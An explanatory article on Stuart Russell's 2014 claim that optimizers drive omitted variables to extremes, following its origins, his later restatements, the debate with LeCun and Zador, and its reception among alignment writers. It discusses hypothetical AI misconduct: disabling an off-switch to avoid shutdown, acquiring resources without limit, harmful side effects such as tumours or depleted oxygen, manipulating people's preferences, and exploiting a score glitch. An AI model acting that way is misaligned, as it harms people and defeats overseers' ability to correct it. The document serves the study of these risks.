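# Stuart Russell's claim that optimizers push unconstrained variables to extreme values: its origin and reception

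## The 2014 comment and the terms needed to read it

In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a short comment titled *Of Myths and Moonshine* on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers answer one another's essays. One sentence concerns optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice among those available. Russell wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If one of those variables is something people care about, he added, the solution may be highly undesirable.

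The sentence has since become a standard short argument in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want. Nobody can write down everything people value, so any objective an engineer gives a machine will leave things out. An incomplete objective is a nuisance that engineers can patch if a powerful optimizer leaves the omitted things roughly where they were, but it is dangerous if the optimizer drives them to extremes, and the danger grows as the optimizer gets better. Russell made the argument again in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Critics have replied that the sentence is false as written, that it needs conditions Russell did not state, or that it applies to textbook optimizers but not to the AI systems people build.

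### The exchange on Edge.org

Russell was joining an argument that Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, had started. Lanier had been thinking about news reports of warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and he discussed them for an hour with John Brockman, who runs Edge. In the published version, *The Myth of AI* (2014), Lanier objects to a "mythology" built like a religion, in which a superior new creature is about to arrive and take over. He has no complaint about the algorithms themselves, some of which he had worked on. He argues that the mythology leads to repeated overpromising, which ends in lost funding and ruined careers, and that it hides the millions of human translators whose work automatic translation depends on and who aren't paid for it.

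To discuss the fear of machines destroying humanity, Lanier imagines that somebody invents a cheap assassination drone that anyone can print at home. Teenagers or terrorists send the drones out to kill in one version, and an AI program does so in the other. Lanier thinks the difference hardly matters, because the harm comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. He sees worrying about the program as a way of avoiding the harder political question of how to control the drones.

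Brockman invited comments of up to 500 words. In his introduction, he named *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, as part of the background. Eighteen people are listed as commenters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, complained in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that some of them attacked arguments Bostrom had never made. The physicist Lee Smolin thought the worry rested on Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing hardware. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why a superhumanly intelligent robot would want to depose its masters, and suspected the worriers of projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. MIRI answered that the worry does not depend on machines having a lust for power. A machine built only to calculate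 digits of pi would do best by turning every available resource into computers and removing anyone who might interfere, and the same logic applies to almost any other goal.

Russell had more standing with mainstream AI researchers than MIRI did. He had written the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. He had also already warned publicly about superintelligent machines, in a piece written with Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) mentions this warning.

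Russell posted his reply between 18 and 27 November 2014, although Pablo Stafforini's online collection of quotations files his sentence under 14 November, the date on Lanier's piece. MIRI published its response to the conversation on 18 November and only afterwards appended a note that Russell "has now added" a reply. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit working on AI risk, was pointing its subscribers to the reply by 27 November, in Jesse Galef's *November 2014 Newsletter*. On LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk is a regular topic, a user called Artaxerxes posted the full text in the open thread for 24–30 November, and one reader, in the discussion *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, thought it a shame that the reply had "appeared much later than the others". The content also fits a later date, since Russell argues with the roboticist Rodney Brooks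 and with "many of the contributors to this conversation", which he could hardly have done before they had posted.

### The reply, step by step

Russell opens with nuclear physics. Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction. Less than six years later, on 3 March 1939, Szilard demonstrated that neutrons could split uranium, and he went home that night with little doubt that the world was "headed for grief". Russell uses the story to argue that the gap between an expert calling something impossible and the discovery that makes it possible can be only hours, rather than the centuries Brooks had suggested.

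He grants that none of this proves AI will be the end of the world, and asks only for a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". He also grants that many of the existing arguments were bad, especially those that rely on Moore's law or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. But he complains that the other contributors answered the bad arguments and ignored the better ones, which he credits to Bostrom and Steve Omohundro. Omohundro, a researcher, had argued that goal-driven systems tend to protect themselves and gather resources.

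Russell's main concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not consciousness. He measures the quality of a decision by its expected utility. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, and an action's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome. The human designer presumably specifies the utility function, and Russell sees two problems. First, the function may not match the values of the human race, which are very hard to pin down. Second, any sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing and to acquire physical and computational resources, because both help it succeed at its assigned task.

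The sentence about n and k variables comes directly after the two problems. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, a page from a project that studies the future of AI, reprints the passage with the problems numbered and this sentence in a separate paragraph below them. The sentence reads best as an elaboration of the first problem. A mismatch between a utility function and human values might do only slight damage, and the sentence gives a reason to expect worse. But Russell does not say what causes the extreme values. They could result from the second problem, if a machine takes resources that the omitted variables depend on, much as in MIRI's example of the digits of pi. They could also be a feature of optimization itself, even when the machine takes no resources. Much of the later disagreement began with this ambiguity.

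Russell then illustrates the sentence with the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold as well. In such stories the wisher gets exactly what they asked for and regrets it, a pattern Russell later named the King Midas problem. He adds that a highly capable decision maker could affect humanity irreversibly, especially one connected to the world's information, billions of screens and most of its infrastructure. This is the closest he comes to answering Lanier, whom he never names. If software can already reach the infrastructure, it is difficult to treat the actuators and the program as separate problems.

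The last part of the comment says that AI researchers had long been working to improve the quality of machines' decisions, whatever the utility function, and that sponsors were spending billions a year on this work. The danger Russell describes could therefore arise from the field succeeding at its ordinary goal, without malice or accident. He wants the field to change that goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", and to treat alignment as an intrinsic part of the work, as fusion researchers treat containment. He does not ask for regulation of basic research.

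At least one early summary of the comment omitted the sentence about n and k that later became famous. On 8 December, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, where Russell was an external advisor, summarized the comment in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). The summary covers his standard of proof, the proposed new goal and the comparison with fusion.

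### Objective, variable, constraint, optimal solution

A car trip can illustrate the terms. A driver has to travel 200 kilometres and wants to arrive as soon as possible. A *variable* is a quantity that can take different values. The variables in this example are the car's speed, the cabin temperature and the amount of fuel burned on the trip.

The *objective* is the function that an optimizer maximizes or minimizes. Here the driver wants to minimize travel time, which equals 200 divided by the speed. Travel time depends on only one of the three variables, speed, so in Russell's notation n is 3 and k is 1. The other two, temperature and fuel, are *omitted variables* because they do not appear in the objective, even if the driver cares about them.

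A *constraint* is a condition that every allowed solution must meet. For example, the speed limit might be 100 kilometres an hour, and the heater might work only between 16 and 28 degrees. An *optimal solution* is an allowed choice of values that no other allowed choice beats on the objective. Let S be the set of allowed choices and f(x) the travel time under choice x. Then a choice x* in S is optimal if f(x*) ≤ f(x) for every x in S.

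That definition uses "less than or equal to", so solutions can tie, as many do for the trip. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drive takes two hours whether the heater is set to 16, 21 or 28 degrees. All three solutions are optimal, and the objective gives no reason to prefer one to another.

The objective includes neither temperature nor fuel consumption, but air resistance makes fuel consumption rise with speed, so minimizing travel time increases it. Suppose the car burns 12 litres on the trip at 100 kilometres an hour. If the speed limit is removed and the car can do 180, the optimal trip takes about 67 minutes and burns perhaps 30 litres.

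An *extreme value* can mean a value at the edge of what is possible, like the heater turned up to 28, or a value far outside the ordinary range, like 30 litres for a trip that usually takes 12. A value can easily be extreme in only one of these senses. For example, 28 degrees is the top of the dial, but it is only stuffy, not far outside the ordinary range.

### "Often", "unconstrained" and "extreme"

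Russell's sentence makes two claims. The first is that an optimizer will often send omitted variables to extreme values. The second is that if people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. The second claim is modest, and few would dispute it. The first is about mathematics and machines, so anyone can examine it without settling questions about human values, and it depends on three words.

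Because Russell says "often", one problem in which the omitted variables stay put, like the driver's heater, does not refute his claim. But the word is vague, because a frequency needs a population and Russell does not name one. He could mean most of the functions that a mathematician might write down, or most of the jobs that people would actually give to a powerful machine. The choice matters because omitted variables with no link to the objective are easy to invent on paper but may be much rarer in a physical world where most things compete for space, energy or money.

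"Unconstrained" is harder to pin down. Read loosely, it means only that the objective does not depend on the remaining variables, which Russell has just said. On the stricter reading, usual in optimization, an unconstrained variable is one that no constraint restricts, and the sentence then covers only some of the omitted variables, possibly very few. The driver's fuel is unconstrained in the sense that no rule caps it, but physics fixes it once the driver has picked a speed, so in another sense it is not free. If fuel counts as unconstrained, the trip without a speed limit is a fair illustration of what Russell had in mind. If it does not, his sentence applies only to the cabin temperature, for which it seems much less convincing.

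The choice of reading also affects "extreme". If "unconstrained" strictly means free of every limit, "extreme" can't easily mean at the edge of a range, because the variable has no edge to reach and could only increase or decrease without end. "Extreme" can instead mean far from ordinary, but the mathematics doesn't define what is ordinary. How much fuel is ordinary depends on how people usually drive, and no formula for travel time contains that information. This second sense is more useful for an argument about danger, because people live within a fairly narrow range of temperatures, oxygen levels and incomes, and a value can ruin them long before it reaches any physical limit.

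### Earlier forms of the idea

Russell presented the idea as an old story, and within the study of machines it was more than fifty years old. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe and Russell trace the problem to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and write that he stated it clearly in 1960. They mean the problem that people may deploy an optimization process more intelligent than themselves, with unpredictable and perhaps irreversible results. This is broader than the claim about extreme values, which Wiener may or may not have made.

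Two examples in Wiener's 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, come close to Russell's claim. In the first, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival. In the second, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

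In both cases an omitted variable is ruined, and a reader who already knows Russell's sentence will recognize his claim in them. But Wiener draws a different lesson. His main concern is that machines act faster than people can follow, so criticism may come too late to be useful. The factory owner's trouble comes as much from the six-month delay as from the badly chosen target. Wiener therefore gives his well-known advice that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. He offers no general rule about what optimizers do with the quantities their purpose leaves out.

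Wiener returned to the fairy tales in his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.*, which shows more clearly how his view differs from Russell's. He writes that magic is literal-minded and grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". Russell's gloss on his own sentence is nearly the same remark. Wiener's main illustration is "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener explains that if you ask for £200 without adding conditions, you will get the money "whether your son lives or dies". The son's life is an omitted variable, and the magic is indifferent to it. Russell's claim is stronger, since he says the optimizer will often push such a variable to an extreme value. Indifference alone would not produce that result; it also requires a link between variables,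 like the one between speed and fuel.

Russell's earlier work raised the general worry about AI but not this specific claim. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of his reply pointed out that the 2009 edition of his textbook with Norvig already explained an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. By their account, it also cited Omohundro and a 2008 paper on AI risk by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, and discussed how hard it would be to build a "friendly" AI. They brought this up to show that Russell had agreed with MIRI on the main issues for years. They did not mention anything in the book about omitted variables or extreme values.

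The document closest in time to the Edge comment is *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, a set of notes that the charity evaluator GiveWell compiled from a talk with him nine months earlier. The notes are GiveWell's summary, so they can't be relied on for his exact words. According to them, Russell doubted that anyone knew how to write a utility function without risking unacceptable decisions. He thought that reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from a reward signal, did not remove the difficulty, because somebody must still define when the reward arrives. In his view, Bostrom's "paperclip argument", about a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, applied to both methods. The paperclip machine is an extreme case, but the notes contain no general statement about variables missing from an objective.

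They do record Russell's view that the main obstacle to progress was the lack of a technical framework for studying long-term risk rigorously, which was also part of the reason few AI researchers discussed it seriously. His sentence from that November falls far short of such a framework, but it puts the old worry about wishes into terms that a student of optimization can check.

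## Russell's case, from the 2014 comment to Human Compatible

Russell kept making the argument after 2014, usually in a looser form. In an April 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he said the most convincing reason for concern was a system that is extremely good at optimizing a utility function that "isn't quite right". He mentioned Bostrom's paperclips and added the example of a household robot that puts the cat in the oven because the fridge is empty and the children are hungry. He did not mention n and k or extreme values.

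Russell told Quanta Magazine that he hoped to prove a machine would grasp most of what people value. It might still not understand some "bits and pieces", but he thought one should be able to show that it could not be very harmful as long as it had the basics right. These bits and pieces are omitted variables, and if optimizers often drive such variables to extremes, as his 2014 sentence says, a machine with the basics right could still do great harm. Russell saw the difficulty. He wondered whether more intelligent systems would need better and better value functions to cover what was missing, or would continue to behave well without them, and said, "I don't know the answer yet." A general law about omitted variables would have settled that question, so he was not treating his sentence as one five months after the comment.

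Russell (2017) warned on a conference slide of AI systems "incredibly good at achieving something other than what we really want", and he used the same words in a talk whose slides MIRI hosts. Beside this warning he listed economics, statistics, operations research and control theory, which all assume, as AI does, that somebody outside the system supplies the objective. He made the point again in a conversation with Pinker, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Control engineers begin with a cost function and statisticians with a loss function, he said, and neither field discusses what the function ought to be.

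The slogan is easier to defend than the 2014 sentence, but it omits the claim about extreme values, which gave a reason to expect large errors. A robot that buys the wrong brand of coffee also achieves something other than what its owner wants, without endangering humanity.

### Midas, tumours and oxygen

Russell repeats the claim in *Human Compatible* (2019), towards the end of a series of examples on pages 137 to 140. He has just argued against banning research on general-purpose AI, because a ban would be hard to define and enforce and the economic value at stake would overwhelm it. The remaining option, he says, is to understand why better AI might be a bad thing. He credits Wiener with the answer that people cannot define their true purposes completely and correctly. If so, the *standard model*, Russell's name for building machines that pursue a fixed objective supplied by people, is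 bound to fail.

He calls this the King Midas problem, and he also recalls Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who tells a broom to fetch water without saying how much and doesn't know how to stop it. In both stories, the instruction would have been fine if the listener had filled in the rest. Neither story is strictly about an omitted variable, though, since Midas's wish covered food, which he failed to exempt, and the apprentice asked for water but set no limit on it.

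To explain why bad objectives haven't ruined people already, Russell quotes Wiener's 1964 book, where Wiener says that human impotence has so far shielded people from the full effect of human folly. A machine with a bad objective does little damage if it can do little. Russell thinks this protection is ending, and he chooses examples with worthy objectives.

In the first, people ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, because Russell says someone dies of the disease every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has induced several kinds of tumour in every living person, because testing the compounds on everyone at once is the fastest way to find a cure.

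The number of people with deliberately induced tumours is normally zero, and here it reaches the whole population, so it is extreme in both senses. The example also depends on exactly what the machine is asked to do. A machine told to minimize the number of people with tumours would not choose this plan. The designers instead asked for a cure, which is only a means to what they wanted, and left out the health of the trial participants.

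In the ocean example, people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the seas. It develops a catalyst for a very fast reaction between ocean and atmosphere, which restores the water's normal acidity but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. In Russell's account, everyone slowly asphyxiates. A quarter is too little for that, since people at sea level would still get about as much oxygen as residents of Bogotá get now, at 2,600 metres. A larger loss would fix this problem, but the example would still differs from the cancer case because the machine has a target to reach and uses only as much oxygen as the reaction needs. The oxygen level becomes extreme in the sense of unusual, but it doesn't fall to the lowest possible value.

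Russell admits that these scenarios are unsubtle. He expects machines in daily contact with billions of people to pursue objectives like profit, engagement, better scores on happiness surveys or lower energy use, rather than orders to take over the world. It may be easier for such a machine to change what people want than to change their circumstances. A machine told to reduce energy consumption might persuade people to have fewer children, and the population would shrink without anyone noticing an attack.

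Russell then generalizes, writing that with practice one can learn to see how achieving almost any fixed objective can lead to "arbitrarily bad outcomes". One of the most common patterns is leaving something one cares about out of the objective. The system will then often find an optimal solution that sets the omitted thing to an extreme value.

Russell illustrates this with a self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible. The car takes this literally and drives at 180 miles per hour, and its passenger goes to prison. If the passenger adds that the car must obey the speed limit, it accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic to stay at the limit in between. It may even push other cars aside at the terminal to gain a few seconds. The passenger keeps adding considerations until the car drives roughly like a skilled human in a bit of a hurry.

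The 180 miles per hour doesn't fit Russell's 2014 sentence as written, because travel time depends on speed, which makes speed one of the k variables in the objective. The passenger forgot to mention the law, comfort and other people's safety, which suffer because physics and law enforcement connect them to speed. The same is true of Russell's other modern examples. Test subjects speed up the search for a cure, oxygen feeds the reaction, and fewer people use less energy. In each case the forgotten thing is a *coupled variable*, an omitted variable linked to the objective so that changing it changes how well the objective can do. None of these examples is like the driver's cabin heater, which had no effect on travel time. Russell's case is strongest if it is read as a claim about coupled variables, although he doesn't say so.

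### The 2014 and 2019 wordings

Russell kept the core of the claim and changed almost everything around it.

| The 2014 comment | *Human Compatible* |
|---|---|
| "A system that is optimizing" | "the AI system" |
| An objective that depends on k of n variables | "omitting something from the objective" |
| "the remaining unconstrained variables" | "the thing you do care about, but forgot to mention" |
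| "will often set" | "will often find an optimal solution that sets" |
| "extreme values" | "an extreme value" |
| "may be highly undesirable" | "can result in arbitrarily bad outcomes" |

Russell's claim loses some authority without n and k. The 2014 sentence looks like a textbook result, and a reader might assume that somebody had proved it. The 2019 sentence is plainly a generalization from examples. This presents his evidence more honestly but makes a weaker case, because Russell made up the examples. They can show how an omission might lead to disaster, but not how often it would.

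Russell's new wording, unlike the old, specifies that "often" refers to cases in which someone gives a machine an objective that leaves out something they care about. This helps his argument because the things people care about, such as air, land, health and money, are also things a machine can use or damage as it works.

Replacing "unconstrained variables" helps Russell even more. Read strictly, that phrase excludes the oxygen in the air, because the chemistry of the reaction ties oxygen levels to the state of the ocean. The 2019 sentence covers oxygen without an argument over what "unconstrained" means. But Russell also merged the two claims of 2014 into one. The new claim is directly about the things people care about, and it has no separate mathematical step to test.

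Russell believes that no list is long enough, and the car example is meant to show why. The phrase "forgot to mention" suits that argument poorly because it suggests that a more careful person would have remembered. The 2014 wording covered variables that designers leave out knowingly, for example because nobody can measure them.

The words "an optimal solution" matter most for the later dispute. Solutions can tie for best, as the driver's trips with a hot and a comfortable cabin do, so it is easy to show that *an* optimal solution with an extreme value exists. Russell also says the system will often find it, but for a variable with no effect on the objective he gives no reason why the system should choose the extreme solution over the comfortable one. With a coupled variable, he needs no such reason if every optimal solution requires the extreme value. The 2019 sentence is also narrower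 than the 2014 comment because it concerns a system that has reached an optimal solution, whereas a system "that is optimizing" may still be far from one.

In the last row, Russell makes a stronger claim by changing "highly undesirable" to "arbitrarily bad", which taken literally means that there is no limit to how bad things can get. He applies it to "more or less any fixed objective", but says only that such an outcome *can* happen. The word "fixed" is also new, and his remedy depends on it.

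### Why patching works for cars

The airport car example seems at first to count against Russell's conclusion, because it suggests that engineers could fix any objective by patching it. Each rule the passenger adds constrains something the objective had ignored. The car then drives right at the limit of that rule and pushes something else to an extreme, but the process eventually ends with acceptable driving.

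Russell answers that driving is a simple task with local effects, and that the systems built for it are not very intelligent. Engineers can foresee many of the failures, and they find others in simulators and over millions of miles of testing with professional drivers ready to take over. Some failures appear only when the cars are already on the road and something strange happens. People may then get hurt, but the engineers learn from the accident and change the software.

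Designers get no such second chance with a superintelligent system that has global effects, because there is no simulator for the whole world and a mistake may be irreversible. They would have to foresee every disastrous way of achieving the objective before switching the machine on, which Russell thinks is very hard and perhaps impossible. In an earlier essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he compared attempts to restrict a machine's behaviour with trying to write tax law without loopholes when the tax evaders are superintelligent.

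People can't count on stopping the machine once they notice the trouble, for the reason Russell gave in 2014. A robot told to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it's switched off, so a sufficiently intelligent one has a reason to disable its off-switch. Russell also expects the machine to keep acquiring money, computing power and knowledge without limit.

The 2014 comment left open whether the extreme values result from machines acquiring resources. The order of the examples in *Human Compatible* clears this up. Russell first discusses the tumours, the oxygen and the car, then writes that "there's worse" and turns to the off-switch and to resources. So he holds that an incomplete objective can ruin the things it leaves out even if the machine never seeks power. Seeking power makes the problem harder to correct, and in time it would tie many more variables to the objective.

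Yann LeCun, the deep learning pioneer then at Facebook, made the case for patching directly to Russell in October 2019, the month the book came out. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had published an article playing down the risk of an AI takeover, which led to an argument on Facebook that The Next Web (2019) reported on 10 October. A LessWrong post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the exchange. LeCun thought one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. He added that people could write new terms whenever unforeseen bad behaviour appeared, as societies do with laws. He compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes kill people, and asked why anyone would leave out the brakes.

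Russell replied that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, and gave Facebook's earlier objective of maximizing clicks as an example. He saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance and putting it into the machine. LeCun thought the Facebook case was unremarkable because the company had noticed the side effects and changed course.

Russell and LeCun disagreed less than their tone suggests. LeCun granted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update a machine's objective. In effect, he accepted that omissions happen and do damage. He doubted that anyone would inadvertently build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had an objective people could no longer change. Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning pioneer, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied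 with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was not willing to accept the remaining risk. If that is right, Russell and LeCun hardly disagreed about the extreme-value claim, and the argument for patching depends on whether people can still switch the machine off.

### Machines that do not know the objective

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He proposed three principles in *Human Compatible* and restated them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Under these principles, the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible; it starts out uncertain what those preferences are; and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

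He and his colleagues made this precise in what they call an assistance game. The simplest version has two players, a human and a robot, and a reward function that measures how good each outcome is. The human knows the reward function, at least in the sense of acting on it. The robot doesn't know it, but its score is the human's reward. The robot begins with a prior, a list of possible reward functions with a probability for each, and revises the probabilities as it observes the human's behaviour, including requests, commands and even inaction.

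In Ariel Conn's *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (2016), Russell said that what people ask for is evidence of what they want but "not ground truth". An uncertain robot would have raised the omitted variables itself by asking Midas whether he meant to include his food, drink and relatives. It might then have offered a safer arrangement in which he turns an object to gold by pointing at it and saying a magic word.

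Uncertainty alone is not enough for this. Suppose the ocean machine earns 1 point for each unit of oxygen it uses, up to 10 units. It assigns a 97% probability to people not minding and 3% to each unit harming them by 20 points. The expected harm per unit is 0.6 points, less than the 1 point it earns, so using all 10 units has an expected total of 4 points. A machine that can learn nothing more will therefore use all 10, just as it would if it were certain that people didn't mind.

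If the machine can ask before it starts, it has a 97% chance of hearing that nobody minds and earning 10 points. Otherwise it uses no oxygen and earns nothing. The expected total is 9.7, so it asks. Russell (2022) makes the general point in *If We Succeed* that if a machine can never reduce its uncertainty about the objective, the uncertain objective can be replaced with its average, which puts the machine back in the standard model. This replacement is invalid when further evidence can arrive, so the machine differs from the standard model because information continues to flow to it from people.

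The same reasoning applies to the off-switch. In the game that Conn describes, a robot can announce its plan and give the human a chance to switch it off, or it can go ahead at once. A robot with a fixed objective goes ahead and disables the switch. An uncertain robot infers that the human would switch it off only if the plan was bad, and since it aims to do what the human wants, it lets itself be stopped. Russell also expects uncertain machines to be "minimally invasive", meaning that they avoid changing parts of the world whose value to people they don't know. This is the most direct answer to the problem of extreme values, because such a machine leaves a variable that people forgot to specify roughly unchanged.

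Russell notes that the robot can be shown to do the human no harm on average only "under certain assumptions about the support and bias" of its prior. The support is the set of reward functions to which the prior gives some probability. In the calculation above, a machine that gave no probability to people minding about oxygen would have expected 10 points whether or not it asked, so it would have had no reason to ask and would have used all the oxygen. A designer can therefore still leave out something that matters, this time from the prior. The designer's task is easier than with a fixed objective, because the prior only has to include the possibility that oxygen matters, while a fixed objective has to specify how much it matters. But someone still has to make sure that the prior covers a wide enough range of possibilities.

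Russell acknowledges other difficulties. People act irrationally, so a robot that watches a chess player lose might infer that the player wanted to lose. People also disagree, and some are cruel. Their preferences change, and a machine might quietly shape them to make them easier to satisfy. These difficulties don't undermine his diagnosis of the standard model, that pursuing an incomplete objective is dangerous, but they leave open whether his alternative is safe.

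### Restatements and replies since the book

Russell came closest to restating the 2014 sentence in the Facebook exchange, where he wrote that economists who talk about externalities are making essentially his point. An externality in his sense is something that the objective leaves out and that gets damaged when a system optimizes the objective. He noted that governments can measure and tax air pollution, but that it is very hard to put a price on the manipulation of people's preferences. "Damaged" is a better word than "extreme" for a warning about human welfare, because a moderate change can do serious harm and an extreme one can be harmless. But it is less informative, because it doesn't indicate how far the optimizer will go.

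A later version of the sentence appears in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on the book. There Russell is replying to Brooks, who had also taken part in the Edge conversation. Brooks thought a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell answered that the machine may understand the problems perfectly well and still not count them as problems. If the optimal plan causes trouble for people, he argued, it must be because they left things of value out of the goals.

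This is a good answer to Brooks, but Russell now infers from harm that the objective omitted something, which reverses his 2014 argument that an omission would lead to extreme values. The new inference is also a little too quick, because an objective can include something people value and still give it too little weight, or accept a small loss of it in return for a larger gain elsewhere.

In the later lectures and essays, Russell relies mainly on the impossibility of writing a complete objective. The first of his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC used Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, according to *Guilty* (2021), a short comment by the London think tank Tomorrow's Company. In the fourth, as the BBC's *AI* (2021) summarizes it, he proposed replacing the standard model with machines that know they don't know people's true objectives, and he saw similar ideas in menus, market research and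 democracy. *If We Succeed*, published the following spring, draws the boldest conclusion, that a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly are all that is needed "to assure catastrophe". He doesn't mention extreme values in the essay, but without them, or something with the same effect, it is hard to see why an incomplete objective would assure catastrophe rather than perhaps only cause disappointment.

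In the argument with LeCun and Zador, Russell offered something like a proof of a different claim, that an agent will disable a human who might switch it off. He described a toy model, a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human in the model might switch the agent off, with probability p, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the agent will necessarily press it, and called this "a simple mathematical observation". The agent succeeds with probability 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and with certainty if it presses it, so pressing is better whenever p is greater than zero. This proves the point about off-switches as long as pressing the button carries no penalty or risk, but it does not show that optimizers generally push omitted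 variables to extremes.

Zador's reply nearly identified a weakness in the extreme-value claim, although he was arguing about killer robots. He asked his readers to find numbers X and Y that add up to 4. One solution is X = 642 and Y = −638, he wrote, but it is not a particularly natural or likely one. When many solutions are equally good, somebody who predicts an extreme one needs to explain why the optimizer would pick it. Russell had already answered an earlier version of Zador's complaint by insisting that switching off the human is the optimal solution in the model as he had defined it. That is correct, and it shows that an objective can favour an extreme action even if the machine has no malice. But Russell had built the model so that the extreme action was better than leaving the human alone, and Zador was asking how often that is true in the real world.

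The essays contain conditions and proofs for the remedy, but no account of when an optimizer will send an omitted variable to an extreme. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes the 2014 sentence and says its truth is "not immediately obvious". The post suggests that the claim probably holds when maximizing or minimizing pushes the variables in the objective to values that would not occur naturally, and that it may fail when those variables only need to reach plausible values.

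## How alignment writers adopted the sentence

Many of the first people to welcome Russell's comment already believed its conclusion. Readers of LessWrong had been discussing machines with badly chosen goals for years, and were struck most by who was now making the argument. One reader described Russell as "an entirely respectable and mainstream researcher" who had come close to MIRI's view. This reader wanted to know whether Russell had ever dealt with MIRI in person, congratulated its staff either way, and resolved to trust the institute more.

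Personal contact matters because Russell's agreement would be independent evidence for MIRI's view if he had reached his own view alone, but would mainly show that MIRI could persuade an expert if it had persuaded him. He probably reached his view partly on his own and partly through MIRI's influence, since his 2009 textbook already cited Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

Another reader thought Russell's framing of the problem could win MIRI support from business. A firm whose trading programs rewrite themselves would want proof that the altered versions still have the goal of making it money, and it could pay for that research without caring about the fate of humanity.

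A newcomer asked why nobody could forbid a machine to do things to people or their property without permission. Somebody answered that every action affects others, since even thinking draws a little electricity from the grid, which slightly affects the power industry and, through it, people. For Russell's claim, this suggests that very few omitted variables are completely cut off from what a machine does. But it doesn't show that the effects are large, and a variable needs a much stronger link to end up at an extreme.

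Russell's qualifier "often" soon dropped out of this discussion. One commenter restated the case against fixed objectives without it, warning that if you optimize one without bound, "you will end up sacrificing all else that you hold dear", whereas Russell had written about only some of the remaining variables, some of the time.

### Perverse instantiation

A member of an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* called Russell's sentence a "concise mathematical description" of perverse instantiation, Bostrom's term for a machine satisfying the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In one of Bostrom's examples, people tell a machine to make them smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into a permanent grin.

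Russell's sentence only partly matches Bostrom's perverse instantiation. It covers what the grinning people lose, such as control of their faces, because the goal did not mention it. It does not cover the perverse instantiation itself, which concerns the variable that the goal did mention. Perverse instantiation can also happen without ruining anything. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from MIRI, discusses a program that learns a video game from its score. If the program finds a glitch that gives very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game its programmers were interested in. That is a perverse instantiation, but nothing outside the game has moved to an extreme. Russell's sentence better fits another of Bostrom's categories, infrastructure profusion. There a machine turns much of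 the world into equipment for reaching its goal, and everything else suffers because what it depended on has been used up.

The reading-group member thought Russell was suggesting that perverse instantiation was likely, and asked whether anyone had more information about it happening in practice. Russell's only examples were the stories of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas.

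### Armstrong's stated and unstated objectives

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made more use of the sentence than any other early reader. He put it at the top of a post about how a machine might work out what its designers forgot to tell it. The post is probably "Extending the stated objectives", which Armstrong's index of his ideas, *New(ish) AI control ideas*, dates to 13 January 2016.

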